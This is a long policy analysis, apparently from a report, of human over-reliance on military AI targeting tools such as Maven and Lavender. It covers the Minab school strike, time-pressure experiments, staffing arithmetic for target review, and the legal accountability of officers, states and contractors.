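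The Pentagon also had fewer people whose job was to look for civilians. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme launched in 2022 that called for up-to-date mapping of where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced harm to civilians over the following year. Their opinion is informed, but it does not establish that the programme would have caught this error.

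Very little of this is official. Admiral Cooper of Central Command testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, but as of late September the military had not formally acknowledged responsibility. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* (The Jerusalem Post) reports that the military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress called for the results on July 13. O'Connor writes that the Pentagon had not released them by November 26. The accounts of the 2019 note, the ignored warnings and the part played by AI all come from the press, often from unnamed officials. These accounts agree that the record was out of date, but they are much less clear about what anyone expected the software to do about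 it.

### A check nobody had assigned

In September 2026, press reports described what the unreleased review was said to have found. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who worked on civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system as contributing causes. Its headline puts more blame on the system than the article's summary does. Some staff at Central Command had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale data. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

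Palantir could be right and staff could still have relied on Maven too much. If nobody had designed Maven to look for outdated records, it did not malfunction when it displayed one without a warning. But staff who expected a warning would have taken its absence as a sign that the record was current, even though Maven would have shown no warning whether the record was old or new. This would be an unusual error of omission, because the staff were waiting for an alert that the system may have been unable to give.

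Others blame people alone. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, drew on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the base was a deliberate target, the kind that staff select well in advance and keep on a list that military lawyers review, and that the military used AI mainly to identify unknown or moving targets. By their account, analysts failed to notice the changes in the satellite imagery and either missed public information about the school or never added it to the database. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, which produced the platform's early algorithms, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career field while the military concentrated on counterterrorism.

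This is a good answer to the claim that an algorithm chose the school, for which there is no public evidence. It does not settle whether people relied on software for a check they should have made themselves. Albergotti also wrote in March, six months before the reports that the review had cited reliance on AI. Just Security suggests that the two views can be reconciled. If Maven took in the old classification without verifying it, AI may have "laundered" an existing error by giving it a false appearance of analytical confidence.

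The press accounts conflict in one respect. If CNN's sources are right, the target-development platform contained warnings and officials disregarded them. If staff were waiting for Maven to warn them, they had not seen a warning or did not recognise it as one. Parasuraman and Riley would call the first disuse of automation and the second misuse. Both could have happened. Perhaps the platform gave a general warning about the age of many records, while staff expected a specific one when a building's use had changed. The remedies differ. If officials ignored an alert, the platform could block a target from moving forward until a named person had answered the alert. If no specific alert existed, somebody would have had to build one or assign a person to check for changes in use.

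The Defense Intelligence Agency kept the record, officers at Central Command turned it into coordinates, lawyers reviewed the file and a commander approved the strike. Each could reasonably have assumed that someone else had confirmed what the building was used for. Having several reviewers did little to help because they all depended on one record. Just Security points out that a legal review based on the same classification would not have exposed the mistake.

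A reliance standard could close this gap by naming who must confirm a building's current use, how soon before the strike, and from what new evidence. For a fixed site in a town, this need not have taken much work. According to Albergotti, Reuters found the school by searching Iranian business listings. In terms of the threshold model, a check requiring little effort would have caught the mistake, and staff had years to carry it out.

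Central Command has since given part of the task to the software. According to The Yeshiva World, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also draw on more public information and follow stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets. It is therefore more reasonable to expect a warning than it was in February. But how much the absence of a warning tells staff depends on how well Maven finds outdated records, which testers can measure by giving it sites whose use is known to have changed. Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so a wrong record stays there for other users until a person changes it.

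### Where software can identify better than people

The Minab strike is also an argument for using more AI. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can compare satellite images pixel by pixel and take in far more public information than analysts can. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing records with services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious ones for a person to review.

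Software can help analysts find outdated building records even when most of its flags are wrong. Suppose a database holds 10,000 buildings, of which 100 have changed from military to civilian use. Software catches 90 of the 100 and also wrongly flags 5% of the rest, or 495 buildings, so only about 15% of its 585 flags are right. A figure that low is disastrous when software flags people as combatants, because a flag can lead to an attack, but here a flag leads an analyst to recheck a record. Analysts would examine 585 records instead of 10,000 and would find 90 outdated ones. They would still miss ten, so an unflagged building could be civilian, but few armies could check all 10,000 by hand before a campaign.

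Operations also provide some evidence that software detects things people miss. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 US raid on the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. While most US surveillance was aimed at the compound, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died. A survivor, Barakat, who lost an arm, told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians, then opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

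The detection was correct, since there was a vehicle, but a detector trained to find vehicles cannot determine who is inside, which was what mattered. A system that finds more objects than people do also gives people more objects to identify. On the Vincennes, by contrast, the combat system had reportedly determined what mattered and the crew had not. Whether software improves identification therefore depends on what it can determine. It can be better than people at detecting a new wall in an image but no help in determining why a car is on a road at night.

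In reply to Airwars and The Intercept, Palantir called Maven's technology "critical" to protecting civilians in war. That may be true, but to show it, the company or the Pentagon would have to compare mistakes made with and without the software. Someone would first have to find out which strikes were mistakes.

### What staff learn after a strike

Militaries routinely assess the damage after a strike. Analysts use imagery to check whether the weapon hit its intended location and how much it destroyed. This helps them decide whether to attack again, but it doesn't show whether they should have attacked in the first place. The assessment would count a missile that hits a school listed as a naval building as a success. If the platform uses such assessments to produce its next list of targets, as Klare reports that Maven can, its data may show that the target was destroyed but not that it was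 the wrong target.

The evidence that would correct the record is often in places the attacker cannot visit, and fire destroys some of it. Declined recommendations leave even less evidence. If an officer refuses to strike a suspected launcher, she may learn that she was wrong when it fires, but if it never fires, she cannot tell whether it was a bus or a launcher that moved away.

Mistakes that come to light are therefore a poor sample of all mistakes. Suppose staff approve 1,000 strikes on a system's advice and 50 are wrong, but journalists and aid workers expose only five. The staff would see an error rate of 0.5%. In the earlier example, in which a wrong strike was 50 times as bad as a missed target and a check was 0.2 times as bad, skipping the check was justified only if the error rate was below about 0.6%. Reasoning correctly from the evidence they had, the staff would conclude that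 they could stop checking, although the true error rate was 5%.

Confirmation that a strike harmed civilians can come late, if it comes at all. In early 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for US strikes in Iraq. Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, reports that the Pentagon admitted one civilian casualty from the strikes in a later review, and identified the victim as a 20-year-old student. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes a Pentagon report, public by August 2026, that accepted that death toll from two attacks in Yemen in 2025. It is not known whether AI contributed to the Yemen strikes. By the time such findings appear, the analysts who confirmed the targets may have moved to other posts and the software will have changed.

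Official findings can also be incomplete or never appear. The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents in which US Africa Command had tracked reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in Somalia in the first half of 2019. In February 2020 the command still acknowledged no civilian casualties in Somalia for all of 2019, and only two over more than a decade, a woman and a child killed in an April 2018 strike. The Intercept (2023) published the Pentagon's investigation of that strike, which accepted that the two had been killed but concluded that staff had followed standard procedures. Such a finding gives staff no reason to change how they check, even though following the procedures had led to the deaths. DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, reports that in 2025 Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian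 harm.

There are legitimate reasons for secrecy, since an enemy would learn from a published list of errors how to cause more of them. A military can keep results from the public and still give them to its analysts. But information can fail to get from one part of a military to another, as happened with the 2019 note about Minab, and restricting access makes that more likely.

Lack of feedback probably has a serious effect on reliance. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who never learned the right answers followed an assistant as readily after four mistakes as after none. Experienced analysts may be better at spotting errors unaided, but experience teaches people to judge a system only if they find out how its advice turned out. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk depends less on whether a person or a machine decides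 than on whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". Without that check, he said, nobody can tell whether AI tools are making things better or worse.

Minab was an exception because the mistake was too big to miss. American personnel reportedly knew within hours that they had hit a school, and one of CNN's sources said that officials understood within days how it had happened. Central Command then changed the software and the procedures, which shows that feedback can work. But this feedback came because the strike hit a school full of children beside a well-known base, in a war that journalists and investigators around the world were watching. A mistaken strike on two labourers in a van does not attract the same attention.

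### Early use of Maven in Somalia

With so little official information, outsiders have tried to measure the effect of AI from public records. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept jointly published Shabibi's analysis of Somalia, which appeared in The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. US forces began using Maven in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes there since 2007, and Shabibi compared its records from the two years before Maven's introduction and the two years after. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny, except for deaths per strike, which is calculated from them.

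| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The remaining 19 reflect more deaths per strike, which could indicate worse targeting, though a single strike on a crowded place can raise that average a lot. The share of strikes that harmed civilians is less sensitive to one bad case, but with only 64 strikes in the earlier period, chance alone could produce a change from one in seven to one in five.

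The analysis cannot show that Maven caused either increase. Shortly before its introduction, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The military also came to rely more on private contractors. Each change could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths without any AI, and all came at about the same time as Maven. The Intercept acknowledges this, and writes that establishing the role of AI from a large enough sample of cases is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

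Shabibi concludes more narrowly that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support this, but they do not rule out that it did, since even more civilians might have died under the looser rules without it. They do weaken the claim that greater precision was an established benefit of the early system. The rise in strikes is also what one would expect from software meant to find more targets faster. If Maven contributed to that rise, it could have made each strike slightly safer and still increased the number of civilians killed.

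The Pentagon could assess how AI affects strikes far better than outsiders can. For each strike, it would need to record whether AI contributed, what the software recommended, what evidence staff checked the recommendation against, and what investigators later found on the ground. It could then compare strikes made with and without AI under the same rules. Analysts could also use these records to see how often the software's recommendations had been right, which they need to know before deciding how thoroughly to check the next one.

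## How time pressure and volume affect human review

An analyst may not open a second source, even when it is one click away, because opening it takes time. Her time may be short because she has only seconds to make a single decision, or because she has hundreds of recommendations to review in a shift. Most experiments study the first situation, but staff who plan air strikes are more often in the second.

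### What people skip when they hurry

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) measured how much of an image people leave unexamined under time pressure. In the study, 45 novices searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, uncovering each image bit by bit with a mouse. Some had ten seconds per bag and others had five. In half of the trials, an automated aid that was right 85% of the time first indicated whether the bag contained a threat. People with five seconds detected threats less well, and when a bag contained no threat, they uncovered less of it before deciding.

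People usually stop searching when they find something, so a time limit mostly shortens the searches that find nothing. A hurried reviewer may cut short a search for evidence that a target is civilian and notice no difference, because such searches often find nothing anyway.

In the luggage experiment, a screener who ran out of time was counted as having answered "no threat". Any process with a deadline needs a default answer. A reviewer who runs out of time has in effect approved a target if the platform keeps it on the list until somebody objects, or refused it if the platform requires her approval.

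Hurried people also tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Adjusting away from an initial suggestion takes effort, and people with less time stop adjusting sooner. When the software's label appears before the analyst has looked at the image, the label acts as that first answer.

### Experiments with time limits

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which people used sets of logical rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some people saw its advice along with the puzzle, others only after giving their own answer. In the time-pressure condition, a timer counted down from 60 seconds on each puzzle, though people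 could go over. In one experiment, 159 people alternated between timed and untimed blocks. In another, 316 people had the timer on either every puzzle or none.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 professionals, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They worked first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

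In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether the two faces belonged to the same person. Participants answered, saw the answer from a simulated facial-recognition system, and then answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

| Experiment | Measure | More time | Less time | Clear difference? |
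|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, 316 people | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or inferior, having seen it first | 41% | 59% | Yes |
| The same | The same, having answered alone first | 36% | 44% | Marginal |
| Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or inferior, having seen it first | 51% | 56% | No |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Wrong advice overturned a right judgment | 7% | 7% | No |
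| The same | Shift towards the AI's estimate (0 = none, 1 = complete) | 0.48 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Hua and colleagues | Changed their answer after the advice | 14.8% | 17.7% | Yes |

Time pressure tends to make people lean on advice more, but the evidence that it makes them accept more wrong advice is mixed. The clearest rise occurred among people who saw the AI's answer before forming their own. One explanation is that people in a hurry keep whatever answer they already have. This fits earlier research by Cao and others, cited by Swaroop and colleagues, in which people who had answered alone and then had little time to reconsider usually followed the AI less.

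When timed, people asked to answer each puzzle before seeing the advice took 55 seconds per puzzle, compared with 41 for those who saw the advice at once. A rule requiring analysts to record their own judgment before seeing the software's would probably reduce over-reliance, but the extra time would give busy units a reason to drop it.

Wrong AI advice overturned the pathologists' right judgments in 7% of assessments both with and without time pressure, but the resulting mistakes were larger on average under time pressure. Their new estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with time pressure and 19 without it. These averages are rough because there were only 19 such cases in each condition. The 7% is a share of all the assessments, not just those in which the AI was wrong.

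The face-matching results show why heavier reliance is not always a mistake. People who saw the faces for two seconds rather than ten gave worse first answers, so they disagreed with the system more often and had more reason to defer to it. It is less clear whether they also accepted more of its errors. On the pairs the system got wrong, accuracy fell by 44% between first and final answers at two seconds and by 31% at ten, but there were only two such pairs for each time limit, so the difference could be chance. Even with advice, participants were only 79% accurate overall, compared with 92.3% for the system.

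AI advice can also reduce the effect of time pressure on performance. In the larger puzzle experiment, the timer cut average scores from 66% to 51% among people without AI, but only from 77% to 74% among those who saw the AI's advice first. The advice-first group did well overall but accepted more of the AI's mistakes, a trade-off that is worthwhile only if those mistakes do little harm.

People may also keep rushing after the time pressure ends. In the experiment with alternating blocks, people who had worked with the timer stayed fast after it disappeared, which may be why that experiment found no clear difference between timed and untimed work. If analysts behave the same way, a unit that learns to review targets in 30 seconds during a crisis may keep doing so once the crisis is over.

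Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in a clinic usually comes from the number of cases, not a countdown. The same is probably true of a targeting headquarters. No participant in these experiments reviewed recommendations for a whole shift, so the results may not show the effects of fatigue and boredom.

### Air defence: Patriot and the USS Vincennes

In air defence, the enemy sets the time limit. The US Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can track aircraft and missiles, label them friendly or hostile, and recommend which to shoot at. In their most automatic modes, they fire unless a person stops them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use two disasters to show that crews of similar systems can err in opposite directions.

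During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air defense system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode, so a person confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified track. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed human and technical failures, including problems with the system's displays, software and operating procedures.

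Crews operating the Army's Patriot missile system had learned to defer to it. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, partly because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to decide. Training relied on rote drills, and the system had a good reputation from the 1991 Gulf War. According to one analysis that Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote, operators became biased towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

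Accepting a system's hostile labels without checking them is most dangerous when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, because even a low error rate can then make most of those labels wrong. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft pass for every enemy missile, and the system labels the missile correctly but mistakes one friendly aircraft in 500 for a threat. The system would be right more than 99% of the time, but two of every three objects it labeled hostile would be friendly aircraft.

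In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Their Aegis combat system showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

It is less certain that the crew knowingly overrode the system. Kahn and colleagues, in their study of West Point cadets, write that the crew "rejected" its output, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". The crew trusted the system too little if they read the display and disbelieved it. But if they never took in what it showed, their trust hardly mattered, and a clearer display might have helped more than training in when to believe the system.

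In both cases people acted on what they already believed. The Patriot operators started from the system's label, while the Vincennes crew expected an attack. This resembles the pattern in the puzzle experiments, though two disasters are too few to establish a general rule. Simply telling crews to trust a system more, or less, is a weak remedy because either instruction might have prevented one of these disasters and made the other more likely.

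When a missile may be seconds away, most of the checking has to happen beforehand. Commanders can decide which areas need a human decision, test the system on the local mix of traffic, and set a default for when time runs out. One such default, in a 1991 Navy training manual, required the crew to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and it did not answer an electronic query about its identity. Such a rule could save a ship under attack in an empty sea, but near a commercial air route it could lead the crew to shoot down a passenger plane.

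### When the attacker chooses the pace

In a planned strike campaign, the attacker decides when to start, how many targets to hit each day and how many people review them. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to figures cited in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Staff could have examined the fixed targets over the preceding months, so nobody had to approve one every 86 seconds to match the pace of the strikes. Two people working 12-hour shifts could spend two hours on each of 1,000 targets in about 83 days.

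Commanders have good reasons to strike many targets at once, because the enemy can disperse aircraft, hide launchers and repair air defences after an attack begins. But staff can still examine the evidence for each target well in advance. Shortly before the strike, they only need to check whether anything has changed, which takes less time than a full review. The school at Minab, for example, had been there for years, so staff could have checked for it long before the strike.

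Some targets fall between these cases. A mobile launcher may drive away in 20 minutes, so the enemy imposes part of the urgency. The enemy's speed can also matter for a whole campaign. Kahn and colleagues note that the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it. A commander who takes a day over decisions that his enemy makes in an hour may lose troops.

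A reliance standard could require an assessment, for each target, of what would be lost by waiting for the check and whether the commander could have avoided the shortage of time. The loss from delay, which the threshold model counts against checking, is real for a ship's crew facing a missile. For a fixed building, that loss may be close to zero, or may exist only because too few people were assigned to review the target. An officer with 400 targets to review in a shift is under real pressure, whoever caused it. That pressure may excuse her for skipping a check, but it does little to excuse the commander who set her workload.

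Software could relieve time pressure by assembling the evidence faster. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that wider use of Maven had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's area from weeks to hours. Commanders could use the time saved for closer review or for more strikes, and his figure does not show which they chose.

### How many reviewers a campaign needs

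The number of reviewers a campaign needs is the number of targets per day multiplied by the review time for each, divided by the length of a shift. The table assumes 12-hour shifts without breaks and one reviewer per target. The 38-day campaign averaged about 342 targets a day overall.

| Review time per target | Reviewers for 1,000 targets a day | Reviewers for 342 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | 1 |
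| 5 minutes | 7 | 3 |
| 30 minutes | 42 | 15 |
| 2 hours | 167 | 57 |

These figures are minimums. If staff rejected one recommendation for every one they approved, they would need twice as many reviewers, and a second independent reviewer for each target would double the number again. Even so, a large military could staff a thorough review. Spending two hours reviewing each target on the busiest day would take 167 people, fewer than a tenth of the staff behind one American targeting cell in 2003.

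The cell that handled urgent targets during the invasion of Iraq needed more than 2,000 support staff. Kahn and colleagues cite research by Probasco, who found that the XVIII Airborne Corps later achieved comparable performance with Maven and only 20 people. Many of the 2,000 presumably gathered and passed on information that software now assembles, so the comparison does not show that checking became 100 times less thorough. But people who handle information by hand sometimes notice errors in it, and a smaller staff has fewer chances to do so. The figure of 20 also predates the Iran war, so it does not show how many people reviewed targets in that war.

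If 20 people had to review 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift and did nothing else, they would have about 14 minutes for each target. If they spent 30 minutes on each, they would finish 480 and leave 520 waiting. Their commander would have to decide to add reviewers or strike fewer targets, but reviewers can shorten their checks without anyone deciding that they should. The record would still show that a person had approved every target. A standard could prevent this by limiting how many targets one person may review in a shift.

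### Lavender and the value of a quick approval

The best-known claim about rushed review concerns Lavender, an AI system that Israel has used in Gaza to score people. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 quoted an unnamed intelligence officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's recommendations. According to the magazine, officers used the time mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database that helped analysts cross-check intelligence.

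Later reporting cast doubt on the 20-second figure. Kahn and colleagues, citing the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, consider it "likely incorrect" that reviewers had only seconds to decide. In their account, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept. Both accounts could be partly true, since commanders could have accepted a high rate of error while some officers reviewed targets quickly. If the later account is right, the most important decision about relying on Lavender came before any individual review, when commanders chose what level of confidence to require.

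Ten people working 12-hour shifts could review the reported list of 37,000 names in less than two days at 20 seconds per name, and in about five months at 30 minutes per name. But what the reviewer checks matters more than how long the review takes. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm a launcher in a clear image, or to sign off on a file that others have spent hours preparing. A check on whether the target is a man would remove the women from the list but none of the men the system had wrongly marked, even if reviewers spent ten minutes on it.

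Critics raised similar doubts in Washington on September 16, 2026, at a hearing before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives. The commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two research institutes. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that the witnesses told members of Congress human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The notice lists nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing mainly presented the critics' case. The figures above partly support that case, because a rule requiring only a person's approval would allow one reviewer to approve 1,000 targets a day.

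### When every strike is lawful

Shereshevsky and Shany argue that AI can bring the destruction in a war closer to the legal maximum without anyone breaking the law, an objection that more careful review would not answer. The law of armed conflict permits attacks on enemy forces but does not require anyone to attack every lawful target. Armed forces have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike everything the law allowed. Shereshevsky and Shany argue that AI removes much of this last limit.

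Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who identify 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that identifies 50 a day, or 18,250 a year, about 180 times as many. If the army attacked them all, the expected civilian harm per strike would have to fall by more than 99% to keep total civilian harm from rising. Commanders judge whether civilian harm is excessive separately for each attack, so a reviewer could approve every strike correctly without ever having to consider the total.

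Shereshevsky describes the argument as theoretical. He leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without such software, or would still strike as widely as their staff could manage. The effect of a longer target list also depends on what limits the number of strikes. If an army has 50 targets a day but only enough aircraft for ten, a longer list could help its commanders choose the targets that matter most or endanger the fewest civilians. If it has more bombs than targets, a longer list probably means more strikes. The argument therefore supports a limit on the number of strikes, or a review when total civilian harm passes a set level, more than a rule about how long to spend on each target.

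### When speed protects people

Fast information can save lives. The Washington Institute reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with getting threat warnings to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. A pilot should usually act on such a warning without checking it. If ignoring a real threat is 100 times as bad as turning away from a false one, then under the threshold model turning away is the better choice whenever the chance of a real threat is above about 1%.

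Speed can also protect civilians. If a drone's camera shows a family entering a building minutes before a strike, a fast system may alert the crew in time to call off the strike. Finding a mobile launcher quickly may prevent an attack on a city. Admiral Cooper said that the United States achieved its military objectives in Iran in less than 40 days, and a shorter war may kill fewer people than a long one. But nobody can observe how long the war would have lasted with slower targeting, so this benefit is possible but unmeasured.

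How much staff check AI advice should depend on the harm an error could do. A false warning usually sends a pilot on a detour, and a mistaken order to abort usually causes a delay, but a mistaken strike cannot be undone. A standard could therefore let staff act at once on AI advice to take cover or call off an attack, but require them to check advice to launch an attack unless an enemy attack leaves no time.

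## Who answers when AI advice is wrong

A rule requiring analysts to check AI advice may change little if nobody is held accountable for skipping the check. A consumer who follows a chatbot's bad advice often bears the loss herself, which gives her a reason to be careful. An officer who approves a mistaken strike is usually far from where the missile lands, so her reason to be careful has to come from her conscience, her training or the expectation that she will have to explain her decision.

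### A harmful answer from a consumer product

Suppose a chatbot gives a woman a weight-loss plan that puts her in hospital. The terms of use she accepted probably warned her that answers could be wrong and limited what the company would pay, though courts do not always enforce such limits, particularly for physical injuries. She can sue for negligence, but under American law she would generally have to show that the company owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable injury. She can also sue under product liability law, which can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful, but she may first have to persuade a court that a chatbot's answer counts as a product. A consumer-protection agency, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, can act against a company that misleads customers about what its product can do. Such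 agencies rarely settle individual claims, but they can make a company change its product.

A jury may also decide that she was partly to blame. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to accidental harm, involving, for example, a weight-loss plan or a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. At first, 36% of them assigned some of the fault to the AI system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, so the jurors had to divide the fault among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where people had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

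Such shifts can cost the victim a lot of money. Suppose a juror in a case over a $100,000 injury first puts 20% of the fault on the AI and none on the victim, then moves half of the AI's share to the victim. The victim would lose $10,000 in a state that deducts the victim's share of the fault from the award, and the entire award in a state that bars recovery by any victim who was partly at fault.

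Some of the people harmed by consumer AI never chose to use it. Parents tricked by a voice-cloning scam, for example, never accepted any terms of service. But they can usually find out how they lost their money, and they can sue in their own country's courts.

### The officer, the commander and the state

If an officer instead accepts a wrong AI recommendation and the strike kills a family, the strike may violate the law of armed conflict without being a crime. Just Security's analysis of Minab explains that a strike on a civilian building breaks the rule that forces may attack only military targets, although the United States considers it enough that the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful. To prove a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, prosecutors would have to show that the officer acted with intent and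 knowledge, and even gross negligence would not be enough.

An officer who sincerely trusted the software's output did not intend to attack civilians. The more she trusted it, the weaker the case against her, so the over-reliance that a standard is meant to prevent can be a defence to the gravest charge. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted intent more broadly to include recklessness, in which a person knows of the danger to civilians and goes ahead anyway. Under that interpretation, an officer who approved names on a list without checking them, knowing that one in ten was wrong, would be more likely to be convicted.

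A commander who orders the strike faces the same test of intent for his own decision. He can also be guilty through command responsibility, which covers crimes by forces under his control that he failed to prevent or punish. Under the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander should have known of the crimes. Just Security describes a stricter test, that he knew of the violation or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it, but the statute sets that test for civilian superiors. Command responsibility also requires that somebody under his command committed a crime. If the analyst, the lawyer and the officer all made honest mistakes, the commander has no crime of theirs to answer for, however badly he ran his headquarters.

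Just Security considers dereliction of duty, an offence under US military law, a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it, wilfully or through negligence. They would not have to show that she meant to hit civilians, but they would have to tie the failure to a particular person, which is difficult if nobody was assigned to make the check. This is a practical argument for a reliance standard, because a rule that a named officer must confirm a building's current use before a strike creates a duty that she can be guilty of neglecting. According to Just Security, the offence applies only to uniformed personnel, so a civilian analyst who left a record uncorrected would not be liable.

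A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not any individual is guilty. The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare made states liable to pay compensation for violations. But the claim normally belongs to another state, not to the victim's family, so the family needs a government willing to bring the case. An international court can usually hear it only if both states have accepted the court's authority. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. In a 1996 settlement, more than seven years after the shootdown, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

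### Legal shields for governments and contractors

Families who try to sue directly face sovereign immunity, the principle that nobody can sue a government without its consent. The US Federal Tort Claims Act gives that consent for many kinds of negligence, but not for the military's combatant activities in wartime or for claims that arise in a foreign country. Another statute protects individual federal employees from most suits over their work. In 1804, before that statute existed, the Supreme Court ordered a navy captain who had seized a Danish ship to compensate its owner, although the captain had acted in good faith on orders that turned out to be unlawful.

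That leaves the company that made the software. American contractors have relied mainly on *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court case about a Marine pilot who drowned after his helicopter crashed. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required it to open outward. The court held that a supplier is immune if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers. But the court said that if the government specifies an air conditioner's cooling capacity and not its construction, the manufacturer can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature, because the contract did not prevent it from adding one.

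Targeting software could fall on either side of this line. If the Pentagon approved a specification for displaying target records without checking their age, the company would be in a position similar to the helicopter maker's. If the contract did not mention old records, the software would be more like the air conditioner. Frequent updates would make it harder to show which specifications the government had approved, and when.

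The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) narrowed military contractors' protection from lawsuits. In 2016 a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of Fluor blew himself up at Bagram, an American base in Afghanistan, and injured a soldier, Winston Hencely. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the man as its contract required. A lower court had barred Hencely's suit against Fluor because it arose from combatant activities under military command. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three, because the military had neither ordered nor authorised what Fluor did. It returned the case to the lower courts without deciding whether Fluor was liable.

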